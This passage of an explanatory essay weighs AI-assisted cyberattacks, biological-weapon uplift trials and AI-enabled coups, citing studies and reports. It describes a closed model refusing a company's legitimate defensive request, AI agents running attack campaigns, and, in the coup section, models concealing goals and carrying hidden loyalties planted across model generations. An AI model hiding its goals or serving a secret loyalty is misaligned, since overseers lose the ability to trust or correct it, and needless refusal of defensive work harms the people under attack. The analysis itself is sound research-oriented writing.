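Most of the figures come from companies that sell security services or AI, and both kinds of company benefit from alarm. Anthropic, for example, followed its account of the espionage campaign with advice to use AI for defence. The account first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is a far smaller claim. Official warnings are only partly independent of the industry, since the FBI's alert on Artex drew on security companies' research. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-assisted campaigns since October against governments and other organisations, but it did not say which US agencies the hackers had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

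The Cairn case is better supported than most because Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's own records, without relying on NorForge, and several of the companies confirmed an incident. Some security vendors have also played down the danger. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that the AI tools had found no new types of weakness and that "we know how to defend against this stuff".

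Researchers learned of several of these cases through mistakes on the attackers' side. OALABS got its files because the attacker had left them on a stranger's server. The hacker with the $5,000 bill had exposed his control system, and the AI agent in the July campaign accidentally published its working files. Researchers therefore know most about careless attackers. Skilled ones who use the same tools and clean up after themselves may be missing from the record, so the known cases could understate the total and make the typical attacker look more amateurish than he is.

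We can't tell from any of the reports how much the attackers would have achieved without AI. This comparison matters because criminals already had automated tools. In November an unknown group infected about 178 major websites through one shared web platform in less than a day, with no sign that AI was involved. Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that his company was seeing more active attacks than ever, but the number of attacks can rise for reasons other than AI.

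*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It reports a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a large university's live network, with permission. The researchers' own agent came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but most of the existing agents did worse than most of the people. One version of the leading agent cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. So a year ago, AI could do professional-level work for under a third of the price, though it raised more false alarms than people did. The test did not measure how much AI helps someone with no training.

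The OALABS case is the best evidence of that so far, because the logs contain both what the attacker asked and what the AI did. AI substituted for skill he did not have, but it can also multiply the skill of an expert. In October, the security company TrendAI examined three groups of attacks on Japan, summarised in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In one, a platform with 44 agents ran nearly the whole attack process against at least 19 organisations. In another, an experienced operator who was already dangerous without AI ran at least six campaigns between January and October, using it only to help write his tools.

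Attacks by AI agents tend to be noisy, meaning that they produce a lot of suspicious traffic that monitoring software can pick up. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that this might make them easier to detect. But Amazon executives say attackers can move quickly and blend in even though the tools leave recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). Detection also helps only if somebody acts on it in time. An attack that begins at two in the morning and takes under three hours is over before most office staff arrive, and the alarm is then mainly useful for finding out what was lost. Noise probably limits espionage more than theft, because a spy who hopes to stay inside a network for months has to avoid detection, while a thief can accept being detected afterwards.

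Investigators are also more likely to notice a noisy attack than a quiet one, so AI-run attacks may make up a larger share of known attacks than of all attacks.

The last doubt is whether AI helps attackers get into a particular well-defended target or only lets them try more targets. TrendAI's researchers concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce but that the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors". The $5,000 campaign fits this description. Its 8% success rate is excellent for an attacker who will take any victim, but an attacker who needed to enter one specific site would fail more than nine times out of ten, even if that site were as weakly defended as the average online shop.

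There are signs, though, that attacks are becoming more skilled. Satter reports that in one case the agents found no way through a large company's main application, kept trying for hours and got in through a subtle weakness elsewhere in its systems. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, did not consider this beginners' work. Another sign is the rise in Google's count of exploited zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows of them. Otto reports that Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. August is only one month, and Google can count only the attacks it learns about. But zero-days have traditionally required expert work, and a near-tripling is hard to explain by better counting alone.

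The evidence therefore supports a large increase in breadth and a smaller, less certain increase in depth. Greater depth would matter more to society as a whole, because power companies and payment networks usually have better defences than a shop's product-support site, and an attacker who wants to disable one of them has to breach that particular one.

### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same skills. A program's owner can use an agent to find flaws and may then repair them before anyone exploits them. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyze the data from the espionage campaign.

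AI can also help with formal verification, which means proving that software does not have certain flaws. A programmer states a property in mathematical form, such as "this code never reads memory that does not belong to it", and writes a proof that a computer can check step by step. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, while a proof covers every input within its stated limits. The method has been too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse, after repairing bugs in some of them.

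This could matter a great deal over time, because a proof helps everyone who uses the library. But each proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. One, for example, rules out memory errors in certain test programs, for inputs up to a set size. A proof about memory also doesn't protect against a password that an employee never changed or a forgotten server. Many of the "unlocked doors" of 2026 are of this kind, so verification would have stopped only some of the year's attacks.

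Those who control frontier AI can also give defenders a head start. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is for the general public and has strong safeguards against hacking, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by six or seven months in cyber skills. If that is right, defenders with early access have about that long to find and repair the flaws that only the strongest models can find.

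The head start helps less against attackers who do not need the strongest models. The FBI found that most attackers with Artex chose cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Rubin thinks open-weight models are getting close to the frontier. Attackers also get access to closed models. The low-skilled attacker used other people's stolen copies of Claude Code, and Sabin reports that Amazon saw hackers steal access to AI models and use it to pay for further attacks.

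Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that an autonomous agent was attacking it. The agent turned out to be OpenAI's rather than a criminal's. According to Forlini, Hugging Face first asked a closed model for help, but the model refused because the request looked like hacking. The company then fended off the attack with help from GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An analyst studying an intrusion may need to ask nearly the same questions as a criminal planning one. The OALABS researchers think broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers can switch to older or less restricted models. Defenders can switch too, as Hugging Face did, but a company under attack loses time looking for a model that doesn't refuse. The case is also relevant to whether open-weight models should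 be restricted, though one incident cannot settle that.

Selective access, such as Anthropic's, is a sensible answer to this problem for organisations that apply in advance, but it does little for a small company that first thinks about AI security when someone breaks in.

That company will probably call an incident-response firm to remove the intruders and restore its systems. Sabin reports Hultquist's warning that such firms are at capacity worldwide and that some are turning cases away. When firms are this busy, even a modest increase in attacks can have large effects. A firm that can handle 100 cases a month can keep up with 90, but at 110 it falls another ten cases behind every month unless it hires more people, works faster or refuses customers. While victims wait for help, intruders have more time to work.

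Hiring and training take time. AI can read logs and draft a list of affected machines, but the client still has to decide whether to shut down a production line. Human decisions like this limit the pace of defence, while attackers have removed most human decisions from their own operations. The programmers whose AI wrote far more code than people could review faced a similar limit.

Unlike attackers, defenders cannot tolerate frequent failures, so they have to check AI's work more carefully and gain less speed from it. They also have to spend money responding to many attacks that fail. If each of the 1,200 sites in that campaign had spent only $100 investigating the suspicious traffic, the total would have been $120,000, or 24 times what the attacker spent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a cheap attack can be a burden even when it fails. However, defenders can share costs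 in ways that attackers seldom can. A software maker can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of customers at almost no extra cost.

### When more effort on both sides favours defence

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in some conflicts, equal increases in effort by attackers and defenders favour attack at first and defence later. They gave ground invasions as one example. When both armies are very small, the invader can go through a gap in the defender's line. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides doesn't open new gaps.

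The search for flaws in software can work in a similar way. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search separately, and each finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender repairs every flaw he finds. The attacker can then use only those flaws that he has found and the defender has missed, and their expected number is

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

This model leaves out much of what Garfinkel and Dafoe considered, but it shows the mechanism. The table gives its results as both sides search harder.

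| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that he knows at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker new ways in that the defender has not closed. The number of these openings peaks when each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, the attacker increasingly finds flaws that the defender has already repaired. But an attacker who needs only one flaw keeps his advantage for much longer. In this example, his chances fall noticeably only after the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

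If AI makes it easier for everyone to search for flaws, both attackers and defenders move down the table. Formal verification could take defenders further, because a proof removes a whole class of flaws without anyone finding each one. An optimist would therefore see the attacks of 2026 as the damaging early stage of a change that will make software safer.

The early part of the pattern fits 2026. Exploited zero-days became more frequent as AI improved, and attackers tried far more targets. But attacks could also rise if attackers were keeping their advantage, and no data yet show a turn in the defenders' favour. Nobody can say how far away such a turn would be, because the share of flaws each side currently finds is unknown.

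The model also assumes that whoever finds a flaw repairs it everywhere at once. In practice the software maker issues a repair and each customer has to install it. Suppose that only 70% of customers do so. The number of flaws that an attacker can use against the average customer then becomes

100 × *p* × (1 − 0.7*p*).

This rises to about 36 when each side finds roughly 71% of the flaws, but falls only to 30 when both sides find all of them. Almost all of defence's later advantage disappears, and more searching cannot restore it.

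That objection is serious, because slow repair seems to be a bigger problem in 2026 than slow discovery. Meyers and the security researcher Guillaume Valadon told ABC News that Artex exploits weaknesses hackers have used for years. The FBI noted that Artex is particularly effective against systems that get less attention than an organisation's main ones. Attackers also respond quickly to public repairs. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed tools for exploiting them appeared within days, Otto reports. Most did not work and were probably written by AI, but a customer who waits a month to install a repair now takes a greater risk than before.

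Two other assumptions look doubtful. The model holds the number of flaws constant, but programmers who use AI write much more code, and people review a smaller share of it. If AI adds flaws faster than it removes them, defenders may never reach the far end of the table. The model also assumes that both sides search equally hard. A large bank may well search harder than its attackers, but a small shop may not search at all.

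Defenders are therefore likely to gain the advantage at different times in different organisations. Companies whose software updates automatically, and whose suppliers use AI to check it, could benefit within a few years. A town council with an old server and no security staff could remain at a disadvantage long after safer software exists, unless someone else keeps its systems up to date.

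## Does AI bring mass-casualty weapons within reach of small groups?

The hackers who used AI agents in 2026 harmed many victims separately, whereas a mass-casualty weapon kills many people at once. Most research on whether AI helps small groups obtain such weapons concerns biology. A chemical or radiological weapon harms people near where it is released, so killing ten times as many usually takes far more material or several releases. A contagious disease keeps spreading without further effort by the people who released it.

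Suppose each infected person infects two others. One case then leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth, regardless of how many people were involved in releasing the pathogen. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or avoid one another, but by then hospitals may be full and workplaces closed, so a pandemic can be systemic in a way that even a very large theft is not. Few groups would want a weapon that could kill their own members, but some have wanted one.

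### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

The Aum Shinrikyo cult is the best historical test of what a rich and determined group could do without AI. By the early 1990s it had tens of thousands of followers, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and a core of university-trained scientists. Its several attempts to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo caused no known deaths. Its nerve gas attacks injured thousands of people and killed eight in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo underground in 1995. But the two attacks together killed only about a quarter as many people as Anders Breivik did alone in one day with a bomb and guns.

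For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult. They concluded that its biological programme had failed, while its chemical programme was more capable than the underground attack suggested. The cult's scientists had repeated accidents, and its rigid hierarchy made it hard to judge their progress honestly. Fear of the police also held them back, even though the police were slow to act. When a newspaper reported traces of nerve gas near the cult's compound in January 1995, its leaders ordered most of their stock destroyed. The cult later attacked the underground with an impure batch made in a hurry.

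AI could plausibly have given Aum Shinrikyo's scientists expert advice whenever an experiment failed. It might also have helped the group stay secret, because a group that needs fewer specialists has fewer members who might reveal its plans. But a group that uses a model hosted by a company leaves that company a record of its questions.

Other obstacles would remain. Someone would still have to do delicate work by hand, obtain materials from suppliers who may ask questions, and test the product, which takes time and can cause accidents or attract attention. AI might not have corrected the cult's wishful thinking either. When Anthropic had experts test Claude Mythos 5.1, the model produced optimistic plans and understated practical obstacles until the experts challenged it.

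But Aum is a single case, and biology has become cheaper and easier since 1995, even without AI. Experiments with today's tools are better evidence of what AI adds.

### What the trials found

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other means available to them, usually the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that early trials found no statistically significant uplift from 2023 models in planning biological attacks. Laboratory trials were rare and either small or short. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with inexperienced staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

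Three larger studies appeared in 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al.) had novices work in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al.) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al.) asked people with a little scientific training to write complete attack plans, which nobody carried out.

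| Study | Participants | AI group | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices over eight weeks | 77 people with the internet and leading AI models | 76 people with the internet only | 5.2% finished the main tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | several AI models and the internet | internet only | answers 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
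| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | 139 people with some college biology | one AI model | internet search only | no material uplift |

The laboratory tasks were harmless but together resembled the work of making a virus. Participants had to work out the methods themselves, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Forecasters and subject experts had expected 12% of participants to finish the main tasks without AI and 27% with it. Only nine people finished, which gave the trial just a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing, so the result is weak evidence either way.

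Other measures slightly favoured AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but their range was 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore suggests that a very large effect from mid-2025 models is unlikely and a modest one is plausible. It did not test whether people could equip a laboratory or obtain materials, because the researchers supplied both.

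On the computer tasks, novices with AI outscored experts in three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. The comparison may overstate the novices' ability, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Safeguards did little to slow the novices, about 90% of whom said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed.

Gupta and colleagues, who worked for Amazon and the research company Nemesys Insights, also studied work on paper but found much less uplift. This may partly reflect their strict test. Expert graders did not know who had used AI, and to count as material, a rise in score had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they improved an old one. Their finding of "no material uplift" is therefore compatible with some uplift. They also graded whole plans,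 which can fail despite containing many good answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly marked answers to separate problems.

Of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans, only the radiological ones passed this test. After the developers retrained the model and strengthened its filters, it no longer produced plans that passed. A radiological weapon could still hurt many people, but its effects do not multiply from person to person.

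The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that AI-written instructions for experiments have since proved workable in a laboratory.

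The choice of comparison group also matters. A company deciding whether to release a model may care more about how much it helps people compared with existing models than compared with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result.

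### Why written tests and laboratory results diverge

Experts write most biology tests, using technical language. A novice may not know what to ask an AI model or notice when its answer is wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practising or watching someone else. An experienced biologist may see at a glance that cells are unhealthy when a beginner with the same written instructions does not. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show the hand movements.

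But missing hands-on skill does not explain all the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 29 of them had used a workable combination of materials and method. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 rather than 21% of the 56, so fewer people had failed at the bench than the original analysis suggested.

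Many of the others had followed wrong advice from AI. Hands-on skill may still have mattered more than these figures suggest, because people who avoided the bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. But models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 trial probably understates how much current models can help a novice.

A long project also magnifies any remaining weakness, because every stage has to work. Suppose that a project has four stages of planning and design, at each of which a novice has a 50% chance of success, and one laboratory stage with a 5% chance. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five is

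0.5⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%.

If AI raises each of the first four chances to 90% but does nothing for laboratory work, the novice's overall chance of success rises tenfold, but only to about 3.3%. A test of the first four stages would show a large uplift, while a laboratory trial of ordinary size might not detect any.

If better models or equipment later raised the chance of success at the laboratory stage from 5% to 50%, the overall chance would rise to about 33%. These numbers are invented and leave out repeated attempts, but they show why poor laboratory results offer limited reassurance when AI has already improved every other stage.

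Automation is already changing the laboratory stage. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which AI systems wrote instructions that laboratory robots carried out successfully. They also cite researchers who think others overstate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. A robot can replace some manual skill, but its owner still needs money, materials and enough judgement to recognise a failed experiment.

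### Who gains most, and what developers conclude

According to Chan and colleagues, lone individuals mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can act on the same help by pooling skills and equipment. They also expect people with some university training in biology to gain more than complete novices, because trained people ask better questions and can judge the answers. The most worrying small group is therefore probably a few trained people with access to a laboratory, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about them.

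Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was hard to be sure whether the model had reached the first level, but treated it as if it had. It concluded that filters, access controls and other protections made the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the second level. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert rated it as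 equal to a world-leading specialist. The model made serious errors of scale and presented guesses as figures, and users who knew the subject were more likely to notice these mistakes.

The margin at the second level may be small. Anthropic called its judgement on the earlier Mythos 5 "much less clear" than its judgements on previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but criticises the company for relying on perhaps fewer than ten experts and for not having an independent body check the result.

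These protections also apply only to models that a company controls. If open-weight models reach the same level, as they have tended to do within months in other fields, anyone can run them without the filters. Specialised biology tools are even more widely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools. The survey examined some of them closely, and 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones in that group were fully open-source. The makers of one such model excluded viruses that infect people from its training data, but other researchers partly restored the missing ability with further training.

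There is little evidence of actual misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The company did not claim that the scientists intended harm (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026). On 13 October, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that AI could change the threat from biological weapons but that the outcome he feared had not happened.

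Chan and colleagues note that no one has published a study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Researchers have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, which is an advance in design, but these viruses are very different from one that could cause a human pandemic.

### Do recipes for ruin exist?

All these trials involve tasks that experts already know how to do, whereas Nielsen is concerned about discoveries nobody has made yet. He defines a recipe for ruin as a simple, cheap set of instructions that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects that scientists will eventually find one and that artificial superintelligence would greatly speed up the search.

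His case rests on how badly people have misjudged what is physically possible. Before physicists understood nuclear chain reactions, hardly anyone could have guessed that a few kilograms of metal might destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer of the Second World War and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. If informed people could miss this possibility for so long, others may remain undiscovered.

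The same example can support the sceptics. Nuclear bombs are enormously destructive, but they have never been cheap or simple to build, and only states have built them. A recipe for ruin has to be catastrophic, cheap and easy, and no law of nature guarantees that anything will ever be all three. In the 2025 laboratory trial, about 94% of novices failed at harmless work in a fully equipped laboratory, so at least that kind of work was hard.

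However, how easy a procedure is depends on the tools available. A procedure that almost every novice fails at today could become simple if an AI system caught each mistake or a robot did the handling. AI could therefore produce a recipe for ruin just by simplifying a known method. This seems a more immediate concern than the discovery of an unknown law of physics, and researchers can measure progress towards it.

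Nielsen does not offer a detailed proof that recipes for ruin exist, and he accepts that sceptics may reasonably ask for one. He thinks people's training shapes their intuitions. Physicists and chemists are used to finding hidden possibilities in matter, while economists think more about scarcity. A convincing example would be dangerous to publish, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence against such recipes than it would be in an ordinary scientific dispute, though it is not evidence for them either.

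### What experts expect by 2030

When data can't settle a question, researchers sometimes survey experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures, and a 12% chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

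The 21.5% figure covers much more than AI-assisted pandemics. The category also includes deception, hacking and AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm to society on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert belief rather than measured frequencies. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The survey is good evidence that many specialists are worried, but it doesn't measure how close small groups are to having a biological weapon.

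### Defences against a biological attack

Nielsen points out that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on the world around it. A disease that would devastate one population may do little harm to an immune one. Societies can therefore reduce the danger even if they cannot stop every dangerous discovery. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for putting several layers of defence in place before anyone demonstrates that AI-enabled weapons work.

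The first opportunity to intervene comes when somebody orders synthetic DNA, because that is when a design on a computer becomes a physical material. Suppliers can check who the customer is and whether the order resembles anything dangerous. According to Chan and colleagues, many screening systems rely heavily on similarity to known threats and may miss unfamiliar designs with the same function. Screening also works only if suppliers do it. EconoTimes reports that Britain's screening guidance, issued in October 2024, is voluntary, though the government may make it compulsory.

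If prevention fails, surveillance can limit the damage by detecting an outbreak early, for example by testing hospital patients or wastewater for unusual infections. If cases double with each round of infection, there are about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round and about 33,000 in the fifteenth. Detecting the outbreak five rounds earlier can therefore mean that health workers are still able to trace and isolate the people infected.

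Vaccines work by leaving the disease fewer people to infect. If each case would otherwise infect *R* others, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds

1 − 1/*R*.

To keep an epidemic from growing, half the population must be immune if each infected person would otherwise infect two others on average (*R* = 2), and 80% if *R* is five. These figures assume that immunity fully blocks infection and that people mix evenly. Researchers used AI models to speed up vaccine development during the COVID-19 pandemic, and newer models may shorten the design stage further. But the first approvals based on large trials came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and most of that time went into testing and manufacture.

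## What could the few who control the strongest AI do with it?

Aum Shinrikyo's leaders relied on scientists who made mistakes and on members who might talk. Presidents, generals and chief executives rely on many more people, any of whom may refuse an order, go on strike or call a journalist. The people who control frontier AI could be the first leaders who can do without most of this help. Such a leader might use this to seize a country. But power could also shift to these leaders without anyone plotting it, and they could do harm by mistake because too few people are watching them.

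### Why leaders need other people

Anyone who runs a project or company with a very large workforce has to persuade the workers that what they are doing is good, or at least acceptable. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million people to operate.

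Suppose that an unlawful plan needs *n* people and that each of them, independently, exposes it with probability *q*. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each person involved independently has only a 1% chance of exposing a plan, a plan that needs 500 people stays secret about 0.7% of the time. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs ten people, it stays secret about 90% of the time.

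Coups sometimes succeed partly because people watch one another before deciding which side to take. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain military coups. Most soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so they support whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers start to believe it and back the coup, which makes the announcement true. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough for a coup, provided the other soldiers cannot find out how many of them object.

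The same logic protects established democracies. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a general who planned a coup would have little hope of convincing them that it had already succeeded. Cooperation also matters after a coup. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who gave power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with their rule. They could not run the country without the people who opposed them. He argues that with sufficiently capable AI, they might have replaced those people.

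### How AI could replace them

Forethought considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. Such AI could reduce the need for cooperation in three ways.

A leader could openly replace staff with AI that obeys one person. The people who build it need not intend a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which should prevail if the two conflict. The robots may later carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. In another scenario, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want to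 add ethical limits, but managers refuse because the limits would slow the work.

Someone could also give an AI system a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users while actually serving one person. Researchers have already demonstrated models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. The danger grows when AI builds other AI. A chief executive whose engineers were all obedient AI systems could have them plant a hidden loyalty in the next generation of models, which would plant it in the one after that. The armed forces might eventually buy a later model with the same hidden loyalty. They would test it carefully, but if one company were far ahead of everyone else, only that company might know how to detect it.

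Even AI with no improper loyalty could give a few people an overwhelming advantage if nobody else were allowed to use it. They might use its superior hacking ability to take over some of a country's automated weapons and disable the rest. Or they might work within the political system through an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power one by one, for example by filling the courts with supporters. Davidson considers Venezuela the clearest complete case. He thinks AI makes this kind of coup more plausible, partly because a leader with AI officials no longer needs a justification that thousands of human officials will accept.

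Each of these would make the others easier. People with exclusive access to the best AI could hide a loyalty in a system so well that outsiders couldn't find it, and a secretly loyal system could give its owner's opponents bad advice.

### How many AI workers could one company run?

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much computation it takes to do what a human brain does. The calculation is

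workers = (total computation / computation per copy) × (hours a copy works / hours a person works).

A copy of an AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American worker works about 1,800, so each copy can work the hours of nearly five people. The figures imply that the company can perform about 10^23 operations a second. The table shows how many workers that would equal, depending on how many operations a second one copy needs.

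| Operations per second for one copy | Copies | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 billion | about 50 billion |
| 10^15 | 100 million | about 500 million |
| 10^17 | 1 million | about 5 million |

The estimate depends on generous assumptions. Supplying that much computation would take about 100 million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, though chips in 2030 will be faster than that. AI would also have to use computation as efficiently as the brain does. If it needed a hundred times as much computation as the last row assumes, the company would have the equivalent of about 50,000 workers, enough for a large firm but hardly enough to rival a state.

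The equivalent of about 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. Forethought's range for the number of AI workers runs from a quarter of that to 2,500 times as many. It concludes that AI could supply far more labour for military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today. This may be true even near the bottom of the range, because each of these fields employs only a small part of the 20 million and AI workers could be more skilled than most people. But even billions of AI workers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

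The exact number of AI workers matters less for a coup than for research. Even 50,000 could replace many of the officials, analysts and officers whose cooperation a leader needs, and their obedience may help someone seize power more than another billion workers would.

### Objections to the coup argument

A company can't easily overpower a country if its competitors have equally good AI. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous than several, but thinks a serious risk would remain even with several. A president, for example, could demand obedient systems from all the suppliers at once. Competition would also protect much less if a small lead became a large one. This could happen when AI does most AI research, because the leading company's AI would be the best at improving AI. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but notes that such a feedback loop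 may never start, or may end soon enough for others to catch up.

Rapid diffusion should have a similar effect. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, nobody will have a capability to themselves for long, though a company can extend its lead by keeping a model in-house. But even when two people have the same model, one with a thousand times as much computing power can run a thousand times as many copies, and so has a much larger workforce. Forethought recognises this difficulty and wants rules against misuse even where many people can use the same model.

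Governments can arrest a chief executive, seize a data centre or cut off its electricity. These powers make a coup by a company considerably harder, since the company would have to hide its plans until it could resist all of them. But they offer little protection against a head of state, who may already command the police and the army. Forethought considers coups by both kinds of leader, and the case is stronger for heads of state because they start with legal authority over the armed forces and need less new technology.

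Among Forethought's scenarios, physical limits most weaken the one in which a company secretly builds an army of drones. Forethought acknowledges that building a military force today is slow, visible and dependent on many people, but argues that robots could do the work. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production. But a low price does not help if robots cannot do the work, and Forethought accepts that they need significant progress before they can match people at all tasks. A robot factory would also need land, power and materials, which are hard to hide. Hacking existing weapons or manipulating a political system requires much less construction. Plotters also would not need to match the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when others stayed out of the fight.

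The most basic objection is that all of this requires AI far beyond anything available. The models that Epoch AI tried on its own office work did not meet its standard for an employee, and replacing a general's staff would be harder. Forethought acknowledged this dependence on future AI in April 2025, but replied that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, and that rules and inspections take time to prepare. This is a good reason to prepare early, but the central claim still rests on plausible steps rather than observation. The history of coups is evidence of how much leaders need other people's cooperation, but not of how well AI would replace it.

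### Power without a plot

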